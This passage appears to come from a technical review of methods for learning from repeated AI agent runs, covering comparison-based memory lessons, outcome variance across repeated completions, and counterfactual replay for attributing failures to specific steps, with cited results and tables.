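In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) also run each task eight times, but use the runs to write lessons. A model compares the attempts, writes a lesson about what distinguished the good ones, and checks it against earlier lessons. On web tasks, the agent succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory. Lessons from comparing runs raised this to 70.1%, while separate summaries of each run lowered it to 61.3%. The two kinds of memory may have differed in length and number of entries, so the comparison of runs may not account for the whole difference.

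The researchers chose eight runs because that allows more attempts than four and requires half as many as 16, but they state that their results do not show which number is best. More runs make a task more likely to produce both a success and a failure. For an agent that succeeds either 10% or 90% of the time, the chance of getting both is 18% with two runs, 34% with four, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. At a success rate of 50%, four runs give an 88% chance.

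Lessons from mixed results were followed by larger gains. The table groups later tasks by the runs that had produced the lessons they received.

| Runs behind the lesson | Tasks that received it | Gain in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight failed | 183 | 3.3 |
| Most failed | 140 | 13.0 |
| Four failed, four succeeded | 24 | 55.8 |
| Most succeeded | 124 | 23.0 |

The gain of 55.8 points comes from only 24 tasks, and the groups contain different tasks. Lessons from eight failures probably come from hard tasks and are applied to similar ones, which would keep the gain low even if the lessons were good.

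Eight failed attempts at a task can still produce a useful lesson if other information, such as the correct answer, is available. In one case, an agent failed all eight attempts to calculate how much a customer had spent on food. A judge model that had seen the correct answer found that the agent had left out shipping costs and some related items. The resulting lesson raised the agent's successes on a question about home decoration from zero to eight out of eight, but the agent still failed every attempt at another related question.

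### The same history with different outcomes

Comparing whole runs can lead us to place the decision that separates success from failure too early in the run. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, studied agents that interview a simulated patient, order tests and then give a diagnosis. For each model, they took 200 runs from cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, stopped each run just before the diagnosis, and had the same model complete it ten times.

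| Model | All ten diagnoses right or all ten wrong | Between 20% and 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% of runs | 34% of runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

The first three models often reached both right and wrong diagnoses from the same interview and test results. In those cases, it would be wrong to draw the lesson that the interview caused a failure, since the model could have succeeded after the same interview. Ten repetitions miss some of this variation. A model that is right 90% of the time after a given interview will be right all ten times in 35% of such tests.

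The GPT-5.6-Terra result shows that this uncertainty depends on the model as well as the task. Even if a model chooses consistently at one step, the rest of its run may still be unpredictable. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) examines points in a game where an agent considers seven possible continuations.

For a strong agent, all seven began with the same action at 84.9% of these points, and differences between first actions accounted for 3.1% of the variation in reward. For two weaker agents, *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* reports a share of about 40%. Repeated runs of a consistent agent therefore produce few alternative actions to compare.

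### Changing one decision and running on

Even a perfect score in SynAct shows that an action is associated with an outcome, not that it caused the outcome. Suppose that the agent in shop B sometimes forms a plan that the recorded state doesn't include. The plan leads it to use the payment date and later subtract refunds, but only subtracting refunds changes the total. The choice of date scores 1 bit, even though forcing the agent to use the other date wouldn't change the total. The same problem arose with the tail light, which was visible to drivers but not to the learner.

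A direct test of whether a decision matters restores the state before it, changes the action and lets the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) repeats a failed run many times from a given step, with the agent choosing again at that step and all later ones. Because the later choices can also change, a success doesn't show that the given step caused the failure. Suppose a run fails because of its second step, where the agent chooses wrongly half the time. Repeating the run from the first step succeeds half the time, even if the first step is irrelevant, because the agent also chooses again at the second. Repeating it from the third step never succeeds, because the wrong choice at the second step remains. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step from which choosing again still changes the outcome.

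This takes many runs. If choosing again at a step rescues 10% of runs, it takes 29 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rescue, and 580 to check every step of a 20-step run. Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. For these, Shah measures each step's effect while holding different combinations of steps fixed, then averages the results. In an artificial example where two steps were equally responsible, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. Shah tested the accuracy of both methods only on artificial examples with known causes.

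A single successful repetition is weak evidence when chance affects the rest of the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement leads to success. But if the original action succeeds in 20% of repetitions, three replacements that are no better will still produce at least one success 49% of the time. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, avoid this problem by also repeating the original action and subtracting its success rate.

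The best replacement for an action depends on which model continues the run. In simulated household tasks, researchers used repeated runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose replacements for actions in its own failed runs. This raised its success rate by 71 percentage points more than choosing at random. When they used runs of the larger Qwen2.5-14B to choose replacements for the small model, that advantage fell by 25 points. The larger model can succeed from situations where the smaller one still needs help, so its runs do not show which help the smaller one needs.

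Reading the record of a failed run was a poor substitute for running the agent. In failed household tasks where some replacement was known to help, a judge model that read the record chose replacements worth 53 points less than those chosen using the agent's own runs. The record did not show what was inside closed containers. When the judge was given that information, the gap fell to 19 points, but the judge still found the best moment to intervene in only 47% of runs.

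Removing chance from the rest of the run can reduce the number of repetitions needed. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) samples alternative actions at one decision, then has the agent take its most probable action from then on. If the environment responds consistently, any difference in the result comes from the changed decision. The finding may not hold for an agent that samples its actions in normal use. In Liao and Liang's household tasks, choosing replacements from runs without sampling lowered performance by 8 to 13 points.

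Comparisons of this kind can also improve training. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to up to four decisions in each run of a programming agent, try one different action at each, and reward the original action according to the difference in the final result. The trained agent solved 41.7% of a set of software tasks, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training for the same amount of time. The method needs an environment that can reliably return to an earlier state, so the researchers trained only on tasks that passed a consistency test over three repetitions. Restoring the agent's computer does not undo the effects of many real actions, such as sending a message or paying a refund.
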